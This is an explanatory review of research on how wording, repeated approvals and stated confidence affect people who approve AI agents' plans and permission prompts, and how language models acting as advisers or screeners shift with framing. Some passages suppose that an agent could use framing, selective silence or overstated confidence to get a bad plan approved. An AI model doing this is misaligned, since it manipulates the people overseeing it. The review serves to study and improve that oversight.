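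*The impact of phrasing on advice-taking under gain and loss frames* (Chang, 2025) varied the wording of advice. In a computer game, 38 Chinese students chose between a green and a blue card 100 times, with advice from a computer-controlled adviser that was right 60% of the time. Advice to pick green was worded either as a promise of reward, "Choose the green card; you will receive a reward", or as a warning against blue, "Choose the blue card; you will incur a loss". Students followed the reward wording 78% of the time and the loss wording 70% of the time. In a second experiment with 39 students, they followed positive wording about 14 percentage points more often than negative wording when the game offered only gains, but no more often when it offered only losses.

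Chang did not present the adviser as an AI system, and the groups were small. The wordings also differed in more than gain and loss. The reward version names the card to pick, while the loss version names the card to avoid, so the student has to work out which one to pick. Chang suggests that this extra step may be one reason people followed the loss version less. "Refuse the move and we lose 30 databases" has the same drawback, because it doesn't state the action the agent recommends.

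## Stated risks and experienced risks in repeated approval

An approver who answers the same kind of request every day learns about its risk from the results of earlier approvals as well as from the proposer's description. The description-experience gap is the difference between choices based on stated probabilities and choices based on outcomes seen over time. People who read about a rare event tend to choose as if it were more likely than it is, while people who learn about it from experience tend to choose as if it were less likely. For example, if a company loses 2% of the databases it moves, a manager who reads that figure may be too cautious about approving a move, while a manager who has seen only the results of earlier moves may be too relaxed.

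### Reading the odds and sampling them

In 2003 Greg Barron and Ido Erev asked people to choose repeatedly between two unmarked buttons on a screen. One always paid $3, and the other had an 80% chance of paying $4 and otherwise paid nothing. Participants had to learn this from the payoffs. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) reports that 63% chose the riskier button. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same options to people in 1979, only 20% chose the gamble. The small chance of winning nothing seems to have deterred people more when they read about it than when they experienced it.

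Barron and Erev's participants also made many choices, whereas the readers made only one. Hertwig and colleagues removed that difference in an experiment with 100 students at the Technion in Israel. Half read descriptions of the options. The other half could click each button as often as they liked to see what it would pay, and then made a single choice for real money. The table shows the four problems that offered a choice between a gamble and a guaranteed amount.

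| Choice | Rare event | Gambled after reading | Gambled after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4, or 3 for certain | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32, or 3 for certain | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of losing 4, or a certain loss of 3 | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32, or a certain loss of 3 | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |

Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if people give rare events less weight after sampling. The last row is the closest to a permission prompt, where refusing brings a small, certain loss and approving carries a small risk of a serious one. Twice as many people took that risk after sampling as after reading.

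Only about 25 people saw each version of each problem, and later studies found a smaller gap. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average gap was 9.7 percentage points when measured by choices that gave the rare event too little weight, and 13.4 points when measured by departures from the predictions of prospect theory. It was about 20 points when one option was certain, but only about 7.5 when both were risky. Both options are risky in the example plan, since either could lead to losses. A manager who knows how much would be lost by refusing is closer to having one certain option.

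Almost all of these people could sample outcomes without consequences before making one choice. An approver can't, because every failure is real. A preliminary comparison by Wulff and colleagues suggests that the gap is about as large when every draw counts. But as Olschewski and colleagues (2023) point out in *The future of decisions from experience*, researchers have mostly studied simple choices between two options with numerical feedback. An approver may get no feedback until somebody opens a damaged file.

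### Small samples

People who sample usually stop early. The students who clicked buttons made a median of 15 draws per problem, and the median in the meta-analysis was 20. In 36% of the trials where people decided when to stop, at least one possible outcome never appeared. These small samples affected the students' choices. All 12 students who had seen the loss of 32 less often than its 10% probability gambled, compared with 6 of the 13 who had seen it at least that often.

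The same thing can happen to approvers. If failures are independent and each approval has a probability p of leading to one, the chance of seeing no failure in n approvals is (1 − p)^n. For the example plan's 2% risk, the results are:

| Approvals so far | Approvers who have seen no failure |
|---|---|
| 10 | 82% |
| 35 | 49% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 150 | 5% |

If each approved plan has a 2% chance of failing, 49% of managers will have seen no failures after 35 approvals, so the failure rate in their own experience is zero. The other 51% will have seen at least one failure, which is a rate of 2.9% or more. No manager sees the true rate of 2%, although the average across all managers would be 2%. With fewer approvals, most managers will have seen no failures, which is why a typical person underestimates a rare risk after a small sample.

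A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. If the true failure rate were 5%, 17% of managers would still get through 35 approvals without a failure. The company could get better evidence by pooling its records, since even at a 2% failure rate, 20 managers with 35 approvals each should have seen about 14 failures between them.

### Recent outcomes and true underweighting

Recency, the tendency to give recent outcomes more weight than earlier ones, is another possible cause. A rare event is unlikely to be among the last few outcomes, so people who rely on those will usually neglect it. The second half of the Technion students' samples predicted 75% of their choices, while the first half predicted 59%. In the meta-analysis, however, recency appeared only when people chose when to stop sampling. They may stop soon after seeing an outcome that makes up their minds, which would make the latest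 outcomes look influential even if they remembered the earlier ones.

Researchers have also disputed whether people underweight rare events that they have seen in the right proportion. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, recount that Craig Fox and Liat Hadar in 2006 attributed the gap between choices based on stated risks and those based on experienced risks to sampling error. If sampling error fully explained the gap, it should disappear among people whose samples matched the true probabilities. Wulff and colleagues examined trials where the samples matched to within 10% and still found a gap in five of the six problems that had enough such trials.

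The remaining gap does not prove that experience leads people to underweight rare events. Of 32 analyses that estimated how people weight the frequencies they have seen, 12 found underweighting and 14 found overweighting. In choices between a gamble and a certain amount, the meta-analysis found that people who had sampled outcomes neither overweighted nor underweighted probabilities by much. Much of the gap could therefore arise because people who read the probabilities overweight rare events and some people who sample never see those events.

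Barron and Yechiam's *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (2009) gives better evidence that people can know about a rare loss and still not act on it. In its experiment, 24 students played 100 rounds, choosing each time between a certain loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20. Both options had an average loss of 3 points. After each round the screen showed the results of both options, so students saw the large losses even when they had chosen the certain loss.

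In the second half of the game, students took the risk 80% of the time. When asked how likely the large loss was, they answered 27% on average, though it had occurred in only about 16% of rounds. At 27%, the gamble would lose them 5.4 points on average, so by their own estimates most of these students should have accepted the loss of 3. If managers behave the same way, asking them how large a risk is won't show a company whether they take it seriously.

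A recent loss made the students more careful. Over the whole game, they took the risk in 56% of rounds right after a large loss, compared with 77% of rounds that followed a round without one. Yet they thought a large loss was less likely right after another. A manager whose last approval destroyed a database may similarly refuse the next request while believing that another failure is unlikely.

Printing the risk on every prompt may not stop people from discounting it after repeated successes. In 2008, Ryan Jessup and colleagues gave people a full description of the odds in every round of a gambling task. Those who also saw the outcome of each choice gave rare events less weight than those who did not. After 35 successful moves, a manager may no longer respond to "2% risk of loss" on the next prompt.

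### What Claude Code users approve

In figures Anthropic published in August 2026, Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused a dangerous command. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 that the classifier would have let through.

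Anthropic sells Claude Code and was making automatic review the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic put the approval rate at 93% and blamed approval fatigue. It also conceded that automatic review can't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

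The 97% approval rate excludes requests that users never see. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. People who had stopped reading prompts could turn them off, so the users who still see prompts, and approve nearly all of them, may be more cautious than average.

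Experienced users hand over more control to AI agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a study that Anthropic released in February 2026. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong.

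### Why approvers stop refusing

Learned neglect of rare failures could explain why testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, since by then they had approved dozens of commands without any trouble. Several other explanations predict the same decline, but they differ in what should make an approver careful again:

| Explanation | What should restore caution |
|---|---|
| Learned neglect of rare failures | A recent failure |
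| Fatigue | A rest |
| Habit | A prompt that looks different |
| Low prevalence of dangerous requests | More frequent dangerous requests |
| Sensible trust | Evidence that the risk has changed |

Anthropic's test varied none of these, so it can't separate them. The decline may also reflect who reached the later prompts, since testers who click quickly get through more prompts in a session and may have been careless from the start. Anthropic did not publish how it chose when to show each tester the dangerous command.

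About 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early. They had answered few prompts by then, so they had hardly had time in the session to get tired or learn that failures are rare. Repetition within the session can explain at most the fall from 17% to 5% in the share who did not approve. The early approvals must come from something testers brought with them, such as habits from earlier work, trust in the agent, or the belief that nothing could go wrong in a study.

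Practitioners mention fatigue and habit. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of the 107 people who answered questions about permission requests said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds". Another described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely. It isn't clear from that account whether the person was tired or had stopped noticing the prompts.

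Research on security warnings gives stronger evidence for habit. In a three-week field experiment published in 2018, Anthony Vance and colleagues showed people warnings about apps that asked for risky permissions. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing. Fatigue alone would not explain the difference, because the changing warnings took just as much effort to answer. The finding suggests that people learn to dismiss a familiar-looking box before reading it.

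In visual searches, such as screening airport luggage for weapons, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (low prevalence). In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and are more inclined to answer "nothing there". Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff showed in 2007 that some of these misses are slips of the hand, which people can correct if given the chance. However, Wolfe and colleagues found that corrections helped much less with more realistic images of luggage.

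Dangerous commands are also rare, so approvers probably face a similar problem. The tasks differ, though, because a luggage screener has to find a knife among other objects, whereas Anthropic's dangerous command was the text of the prompt itself. Anyone who read and understood the prompt would have found the command. Low prevalence may explain why people stop reading prompts, but it can't explain why careful readers miss dangerous commands.

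Some approvers may not understand what they read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effects clear. People mostly report cases that went wrong, so these counts don't measure how often prompts work, but they suggest that unclear prompts cause some bad approvals without any fatigue or neglect. This explanation fits Anthropic's test less well, because the planted command was clearly dangerous to someone who knew the command language.

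### When trust is sensible

Since most prompts probably concern safe commands, approving nearly everything can be the right policy. Experience can also justify more trust. Suppose a manager thinks an agent's failure rate is equally likely to be 2% or 0.1% per move. After 35 moves without a failure, the manager should consider the lower rate 66% likely, and after 150 such moves, 95% likely.

That reasoning holds only if the manager can notice failures and the next request resembles the earlier ones. 150 successful copies provide no evidence about a command that deletes the originals. Many practitioners seem to understand this, as 76.6% of those surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But most of Anthropic's testers approved exactly the kind of request that should have stood out. The two groups were different people,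 but the contrast is a reason to doubt what approvers say about their own care.

Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan that also suggests this. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

The February study offers some evidence that people's trust is sensible, since a person who had merely stopped paying attention would not interrupt the agent more often. But people interrupt for many reasons. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder reports that on Anthropic's programming interface, 87% of actions in simple tasks had some human oversight, compared with 67% in complex ones. One might expect the reverse if people matched their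 oversight to the risk, although a complex task can involve too many steps for anyone to check.

Sensible trust therefore probably accounts for most of the 97%. It doesn't account well for the 86.4% of testers who approved a dangerous command. The simplest explanation is that they weren't reading what they approved. Habit, the rarity of dangerous commands and a long run of uneventful approvals are all plausible reasons. Nobody seems to have measured whether users refuse more prompts just after an agent has caused damage, which would be the most direct test of learned neglect.

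### What a 39% rejection rate can show

The higher rejection rate for plans fits the description-experience gap, because a plan describes what is about to happen, while a long series of prompts leaves the user to rely on experience. It also fits the other explanations. Plans are less frequent than prompts, so users have less chance to tire of them or to start approving them out of habit. Users also lose little by rejecting a plan, because the work has not begun.

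A rejection rate can't show whether users reject the right plans. Suppose 10 of 100 plans contain a serious flaw, and two users each reject 39 plans. A careful user could reject all 10 flawed plans, along with 29 sound ones that were not quite what the user wanted. A user who rejected plans at random would catch about 4 of the flawed ones and approve the rest.

In the only experiment available for comparison, most of He and colleagues' participants trusted a faulty plan that they could not edit. But that plan was for an everyday task, so the result is weak evidence of how programmers review plans for their own code. Anthropic could test this by planting a harmful step in some plans, as it did with commands, and comparing how many users reject those plans with how many reject the same plans without the harmful step.

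## An AI system's stated accuracy, confidence and uncertainty

A manager who can't check every step of a plan may rely on what the agent reports about its own reliability. That report can mix up three different quantities:

| Quantity | Question it answers | What the agent could write |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often have the agent's forecasts been right? | "90% of my forecasts for past moves were right" |
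| Confidence | How likely is this forecast to be right? | "I am 60% sure of the forecast for this move" |
| Outcome uncertainty | What could happen even if the forecast is right? | "Each database has a 2% chance of being lost" |

All of these sentences can be true of the example plan. The agent may have a good record and still be less sure this time because it could not inspect the company's oldest disks. Suppose the move would lose 100 databases instead of 20 if the forecast is wrong. With 60% confidence, the expected loss is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 100 = 52 databases, slightly more than the 50 the company would lose by staying. A manager who used the 90% accuracy figure instead would expect to lose 28 and approve the move. The manager could make a similar mistake by taking "98% of the databases will survive" to mean that the agent is 98% sure.

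### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it turns out to be right. Of all the forecasts it makes with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct, and the same should hold at every other level. For any stated confidence c:

P(forecast is right | stated confidence is c) = c

Researchers often measure a system's average calibration error by grouping its forecasts by confidence, finding the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose an agent states 95% confidence in each of 100 forecasts, of which 85 are right, and 70% in each of another 100, of which 70 are right. The gaps are 10 points and zero, so the average calibration error is 5 points.

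A confidence figure can be well calibrated without being useful. An agent whose plans work 80% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it wrote "80% sure" on every plan, but the figure would not help a manager tell the good plans from the bad. The figure helps with that only if the agent states higher confidence in the plans that work than in those that fail.

High confidence is also hard to check. As with an approver's clean record, a few dozen successes aren't enough to reliably distinguish an agent that is right 98% of the time from one that is right 95%.

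Language models have often been poorly calibrated. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before it was trained to be a helpful assistant, but much less closely afterwards. In 2024 Miao Xiong and colleagues found that models asked to state their confidence tended to be overconfident and mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that common tests encourage guessing, because a model gets no credit for answering "I don't know". Newer models may do better, but good calibration on exam questions would not show that an agent is calibrated about a company's databases.

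Readers may reward overconfidence too. Gideon Keren and Karl Teigen reported in 2001 that people prefer high-probability forecasts to more moderate ones. An agent that learns from approvals could therefore learn to overstate its confidence.

### "80% accurate" and "20% wrong"

A system's accuracy rate and error rate give the same information, so attribute framing should make the system sound better when the text states its accuracy rather than its error rate. Experiments on AI systems provide stronger evidence for this effect on people's opinions of a system than on their decisions.

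In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) asked 468 people to choose an AI system for use in medicine, hiring, lending or criminal justice. One system was 75% accurate and fully transparent, another was 85% accurate and partly transparent, and the third was 95% accurate but gave no insight into its decisions. Half of the participants read error rates of 25%, 15% and 5% instead.

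People who read accuracy rates rated their chosen system slightly higher on five-point scales, by 0.17 points for competence and 0.18 points for trust. The wording had no significant effect on which system people chose. The area of use mattered more, as people in the medical version were more willing to give up transparency for accuracy.

Each person in this experiment compared three systems, all described by accuracy rates or all by error rates, so the wording could not favor one system as directly as it can favor a plan that an approver reads alone. The wording could still have changed how large the differences looked, since a drop from 25% to 5% wrong is proportionally much larger than a rise from 75% to 95% right. Choices leaned toward the more accurate systems when people read error rates, and the experiment can't rule out a sizable effect. If half of the people who read error rates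 chose the most accurate system, the 95% confidence interval would allow anything from 37% to 53% among those who read accuracy rates.

Other experiments did find changes in behavior. Hunsicker and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Septiari and Goedono, in which people were more likely to accept a decision aid's recommendations when told it was correct in 8 out of 10 cases than when told it was incorrect in 2 out of 10. In 2005 Lacson and colleagues found that whether a diagnostic aid was described as 80% correct or 20% incorrect influenced people's use of it. Both studies concerned a single aid, which makes them closer to an approval decision than a choice among three systems would be.

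People may also misjudge an accuracy figure however it is worded. In prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula for gains gives a 95% probability a weight of 0.79 and a 20% probability a weight of 0.26. If managers weighted accuracy figures the same way, they would give a very reliable agent less credit than it deserves and a poor one more. This is only an analogy, because the formula comes from choices between gambles, not judgments of AI systems.

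### When an overall figure hides the errors

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested how people respond to an AI system's wrong answers. In their first experiment, 175 students classified pictures of tissue as showing an invented disease or not, depending on which of two colors covered more of the picture. An AI system recommended an answer for each of 60 pictures. It was wrong on 10 of them, all with the same mix of colors, 40% dark and 60% light. One group read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, another group read that 80% were correct, and a third group read no figure.

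The group given no figure followed the wrong advice more as the task went on. By the second half of the assisted task, it made significantly more errors on the pictures with wrong advice than the group that had read "20% wrong". The "80% correct" group did not differ significantly from either, so the direct comparison between the two wordings doesn't establish Vicente and Matute's conclusion that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy.

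Afterward, the students estimated how often the AI had been wrong, which was about 17% of the time. The average estimates were 22% in the group with no figure, 27% in the "20% wrong" group and 35% in the "80% correct" group. The students who had read no figure came closest, yet they had been the most likely to follow the bad advice. They knew roughly how often the AI was wrong but didn't act on it, much as the players overestimated a rare loss and still risked it.

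An overall rate was also the wrong figure for this task, because the AI was always right about most kinds of picture and always wrong about one. Students needed to know which kind to distrust. Similarly, if the 20 databases that the example move would destroy were all in an old format, the agent could truthfully report that copying works for 98% of databases, although it would fail for every database in that format.

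A general warning can help even if it includes no numbers. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, people who read that AI systems can be wrong or biased were less likely to pick up the AI's bias. In the third, the warning gave some protection, but people who had help from the AI still made more errors than people who worked alone.

Wording may matter little when people can easily check the advice. In *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025), 30 people rode in a simulated self-driving car that advised them whether to brake at a crossing. The advice was right 100%, 75% or 50% of the time, depending on the group. Before each ride, a text described the car as having, for instance, a "relatively high" chance of success or a "relatively low" chance of failure.

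The framing had no significant effect on trust or on whether people followed the advice, but the advice's actual reliability affected both. The three groups followed 100%, 76% and 52% of the suggestions, almost exactly the share that was right, and people made the correct choice 98% of the time. They could see whether anyone was crossing. A manager reading a migration plan can't check it that way, so this small experiment provides little evidence about approvals that depend on what the agent reports.

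### Saying nothing about accuracy

An agent may do best by not mentioning its accuracy. In *The effect of message framing and timing on the acceptance* (Kim and Song, 2020), people solved a problem with an AI system's help. They found its suggestion more reasonable, and accepted it more often, when they had no information about its performance than when they read a positive or negative description of it. They also found the suggestion more reasonable when it came before they had made their own decision. In later papers, Hunsicker and colleagues write that people accepted more suggestions after the positive description than after the negative one, while Vicente and Matute write that there was no difference.

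People may accept more advice when no accuracy figure is given because they expect machines to be nearly perfect. Someone who assumes that an AI system is right 95% of the time will be disappointed to read that it is "80% accurate". Accepting less of its advice is then a sensible response to new information, not a framing effect. These high expectations also give a proposer with a mediocre record a reason to leave the record out.

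Descriptions of an AI system that don't mention its accuracy can also change how much people trust it. In *The Effect of Framing AI Characteristics on Trust and Reliance*, Strunk, Nissen and Smolnik (2025) tested 592 people who were choosing electricity tariffs. Describing the system's ability to learn in positive terms increased trust, but describing its autonomy in positive terms made people rely on it less. A manager might therefore rely less on an agent that is promoted as working independently.

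*Building trust in artificial intelligence* (University at Buffalo School of Management, 2025) reports that users forgave an AI's small errors more readily when they had read that it was competent, but that no positive framing restored their trust after a major error.

### Confident advice and hedged advice

An AI system's stated confidence in an answer can influence people even when the answer is wrong. In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared advice that an AI system gave with high or low certainty. High-certainty advice made people more confident in their own decisions by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Whether the advice was correct affected their confidence about half as much.

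Relying more on an AI system when it states high confidence is reasonable if the system is calibrated, since its confident advice is then more likely to be right. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues showed people an AI system's confidence while they predicted strangers' incomes. People followed the system more when its confidence was high, but their final predictions were no more accurate overall. A confidence figure can improve decisions only if people also know something the system doesn't, so that they can do better in the cases where it is unsure.

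An AI system's stated confidence can do harm when it is miscalibrated. Jingshu Li and colleagues found in 2024 that people relied too much on an overconfident AI and too little on an underconfident one, and mostly failed to notice the miscalibration. People who were told about it became more suspicious and often rejected good advice as well, so their decisions did not improve.

An agent can also express doubt in words. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this with 404 people who answered medical questions with help from an AI search engine. When the AI began its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and gave more correct answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Hedging reduced people's reliance on the AI's wrong answers but did not eliminate it.

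Hedges are less useful when they lead people to distrust everything. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study that gave 400 people logic questions and estimation tasks. It tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of low-confidence words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced overreliance in some conditions, but they generally did not help people accept good advice and reject bad advice. Some participants became more confident after making a poor choice about whether to rely on the AI.

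*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Changing how the advice was presented changed how often people followed it, but not how well they distinguished right advice from wrong. If a manager rejects more plans after reading a hedge, the company still needs to check whether those plans were bad.

### Long explanations

A long explanation can also make an AI system seem confident. In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared how likely language models were to be right with how likely people thought they were. People who read the models' standard explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but those answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging which answers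 to believe.

That last result supports hedging more strongly than a general disclaimer does, because the hedges appeared where the model was more likely to be wrong. The result depends on the model having a useful internal measure of confidence, and it came from questions with known answers, whereas nobody can score a migration forecast so quickly.

Explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who read ChatGPT's explanations were less accurate when its answer was wrong. Access to sources may help people spot incorrect answers, but citations can increase trust even when they support the answer poorly, according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026). So a manager should not treat a ten-page plan as safer than a one-page plan unless the extra pages contain something they can check.

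### An adviser that sometimes gives no advice

An agent that is unsure can also decline to recommend anything, which researchers call abstention. This might make people value the advice they do get, or annoy those who wanted help. Their reaction may depend on how much they trust their own judgment. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an analysis in which people adopted an AI's answer 82% of the time when they had the least confidence in their own first answer, and 36% of the time when they had the most.

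In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested abstention with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions. For each decision, they chose an answer, read the AI's advice, and could then change their choice. For half of the participants, chosen at random, the AI gave no advice on two of the middle decisions. They had read that it would advise only when its input was likely to help. The researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions, where everyone received advice.

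| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as more expert (top 30%) | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| Everyone else | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

The difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant, but the small drop among less expert participants was not. Abstention mainly kept the self-rated experts from accepting less of the AI's advice as the session went on. Among those whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the session when the AI always advised, but rose from 61% to 67% when it sometimes abstained.

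Wolczynski and colleagues think constant advice tires people who would rather trust themselves. Self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but the researchers estimate that this explains only about 2 percentage points of the increase in acceptance, leaving most of it unexplained.

The AI chose at random when to stay silent, and all the advice it gave was sound, so people became more receptive without the advice getting any better. This was harmless in the experiment, and the self-rated experts' final answers improved. But a proposer could use the same method to make a confident manager more receptive to a bad plan. The experiment did not test whether people would notice bad advice, because the AI never gave any.

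Abstaining on a plan also differs from abstaining on a question about credit cards, because if the agent makes no recommendation about the databases, they stay where they are and the company expects to lose 50. The agent should at least report both options and what it doesn't know about them.

### Whether to show the figures

The best reason to show an AI system's accuracy figure is that people who don't see one seem to assume the system is more accurate than it is. In experiments by Kim and Song and by Vicente and Matute, people who saw no figure were more willing to follow the AI than people who saw one. Omitting the figure because some readers will misjudge it would benefit the agents with the worst records.

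The accuracy figure should come from the company's own records and cover plans like the one under review. A statement such as "36 of this agent's 40 forecasts for moves like this were right, and 4 were wrong" gives both the gain and loss frames and shows how little evidence there is. The company should also report how bad the results were when the forecasts were wrong, since four small errors matter less than one that destroyed every database.

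There is less reason to show the agent's confidence in a particular plan, because a precise-looking but miscalibrated number may be worse than none. A company can test calibration by recording each stated confidence before a plan runs and comparing it with the result. Until the company has enough results, the agent could describe what it is unsure about, such as the disks it could not inspect, and let the manager decide whether to have someone check them.

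A manager doesn't always need an exact probability to decide. In the example with 20 losses if the forecast is right and 100 if it is wrong, moving and staying have equal expected losses when the forecast has a 62.5% chance of being right. If the agent states 95% confidence and has been 15 points too confident in the past, the adjusted figure is 80%, and moving is still better. If it states 70% and has been 10 points too confident, the adjusted figure is 60%, and the manager should refuse or ask for the old disks to be checked first.

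## Language models that write, pass on or screen framed proposals

Language models can have three roles in the approval of a plan. As a writer, a model drafts or summarizes the plan. As an adviser, it reads the description and recommends a decision, for example when a manager is unsure and asks for a second opinion. As a screener, it checks the plan before the manager sees it or decides in the manager's place, as Claude Code's automatic review does with commands.

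Framing is harder to notice when it affects an adviser or a screener. If the agent writes "20 databases will be lost" and the adviser answers "no", a manager who reads only the answer never sees the figure and can't convert it into the number saved. People may discount an agent's advice about its own plan, but they have less reason to discount advice from a separate adviser, even though it has read the agent's wording.

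### Advice that changes with the wording

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models as advisers on 240 decisions about health care, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights. Each decision had a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of a good outcome. The text gave either that chance or the chance that the good outcome would not happen, and the models answered yes, no or uncertain.

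The wording changed the answer in 32.4% of 6,644 matched groups, but it switched the answer between yes and no in only 0.63%. In 1,301 groups the answer went from "uncertain" in the gain wording to "no" in the loss wording, and in another 681 from "yes" to "uncertain". Together these make up 92% of the changes, so when the answer changed, the loss wording almost always made it more negative. That could matter to a manager, who might have the old disks checked after an "uncertain" but drop the plan after a "no".

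GPT-4o-mini changed its answer most often, in 63% of groups. The other six models ranged from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 33% for GPT-5, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash at 23%. Some of these changes are random, because a model can give different answers to the same question. In a smaller test with three of the models and 32 decisions, repeating the same text changed the answer 7% of the time, while changing the frame did so 34% of the time.

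Zhang and colleagues used the smaller test to compare two remedies. Restating the probabilities in a standard form that always gave the chances of both success and failure cut the changes from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same rate as repetition alone produced. Instructing the models to work out both probabilities and base their advice on them was much less effective, cutting the changes only to 22.8%.

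A company could do this with a short program that turns both "980 databases will be safe" and "20 databases will be lost" into "98% survive and 2% are lost" before the adviser reads the plan. The program would have to restate the outcome of staying in the same way, and it couldn't supply the 5% forecast if the agent left it out. Consistent advice can also be bad, since a model that answered "no" to everything would pass this test but block the example plan every time.

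The effect may also be smaller for plans that are very likely to succeed. Loss wording raised the models' risk ratings by 0.54 points on a five-point scale when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 points when it was 80%. The example plan's 98% chance of success is outside the tested range.

Stating probabilities in a standard format doesn't correct frames that work by emphasis. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas to stress different values, a different time horizon or more vivid consequences, without changing the facts. Three small open models from 2024 changed their decisions 28.6% of the time on average. Much of that was ordinary instability, since plain paraphrases changed about 18% of decisions.

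Stressing different values had the clearest effect, changing 36% to 47% of decisions, compared with 18% to 22% for paraphrases. Vivid wording had no more effect than a paraphrase. If small models react to software plans in the same way, an agent could sway a small model acting as an adviser more by writing about "protecting customers" than by describing a frightening worst case.

### Screeners that choose between options

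In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 models and 360 people to choose between gambles worded as gains or as losses. The frame hardly affected reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and these models mostly chose the higher expected payoff. They included GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The frame affected conversational models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, more than it affected people. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning causes the difference between the two groups of models.

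The conversational models also chose very differently when they read a list of past payoffs instead of stated odds, while the leading reasoning models changed less. A company that screens proposals with a conversational model might therefore get different verdicts depending on whether it gives the model the agent's failure rate or a log of the agent's past moves. However, the experiment used only three pairs of gambles.

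Reasoning may protect advice from framing less well than it protects choices between gambles. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in both studies. The frame hardly affected its choices between gambles but changed its advice in 33% of Zhang and colleagues' groups. A likely reason is that a model can calculate the expected value of a gamble over money, whereas the right advice about a medical treatment depends on how much the patient minds each outcome.

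Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested whether more information helps models that answer without a reasoning step. Their four problems resembled the disease problem, with people, money, equipment or forest at risk. Before choosing, a model could open up to two, three or four of seven cards with information such as cost, timing and the worst case. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option with gain wording than with loss wording.

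| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |

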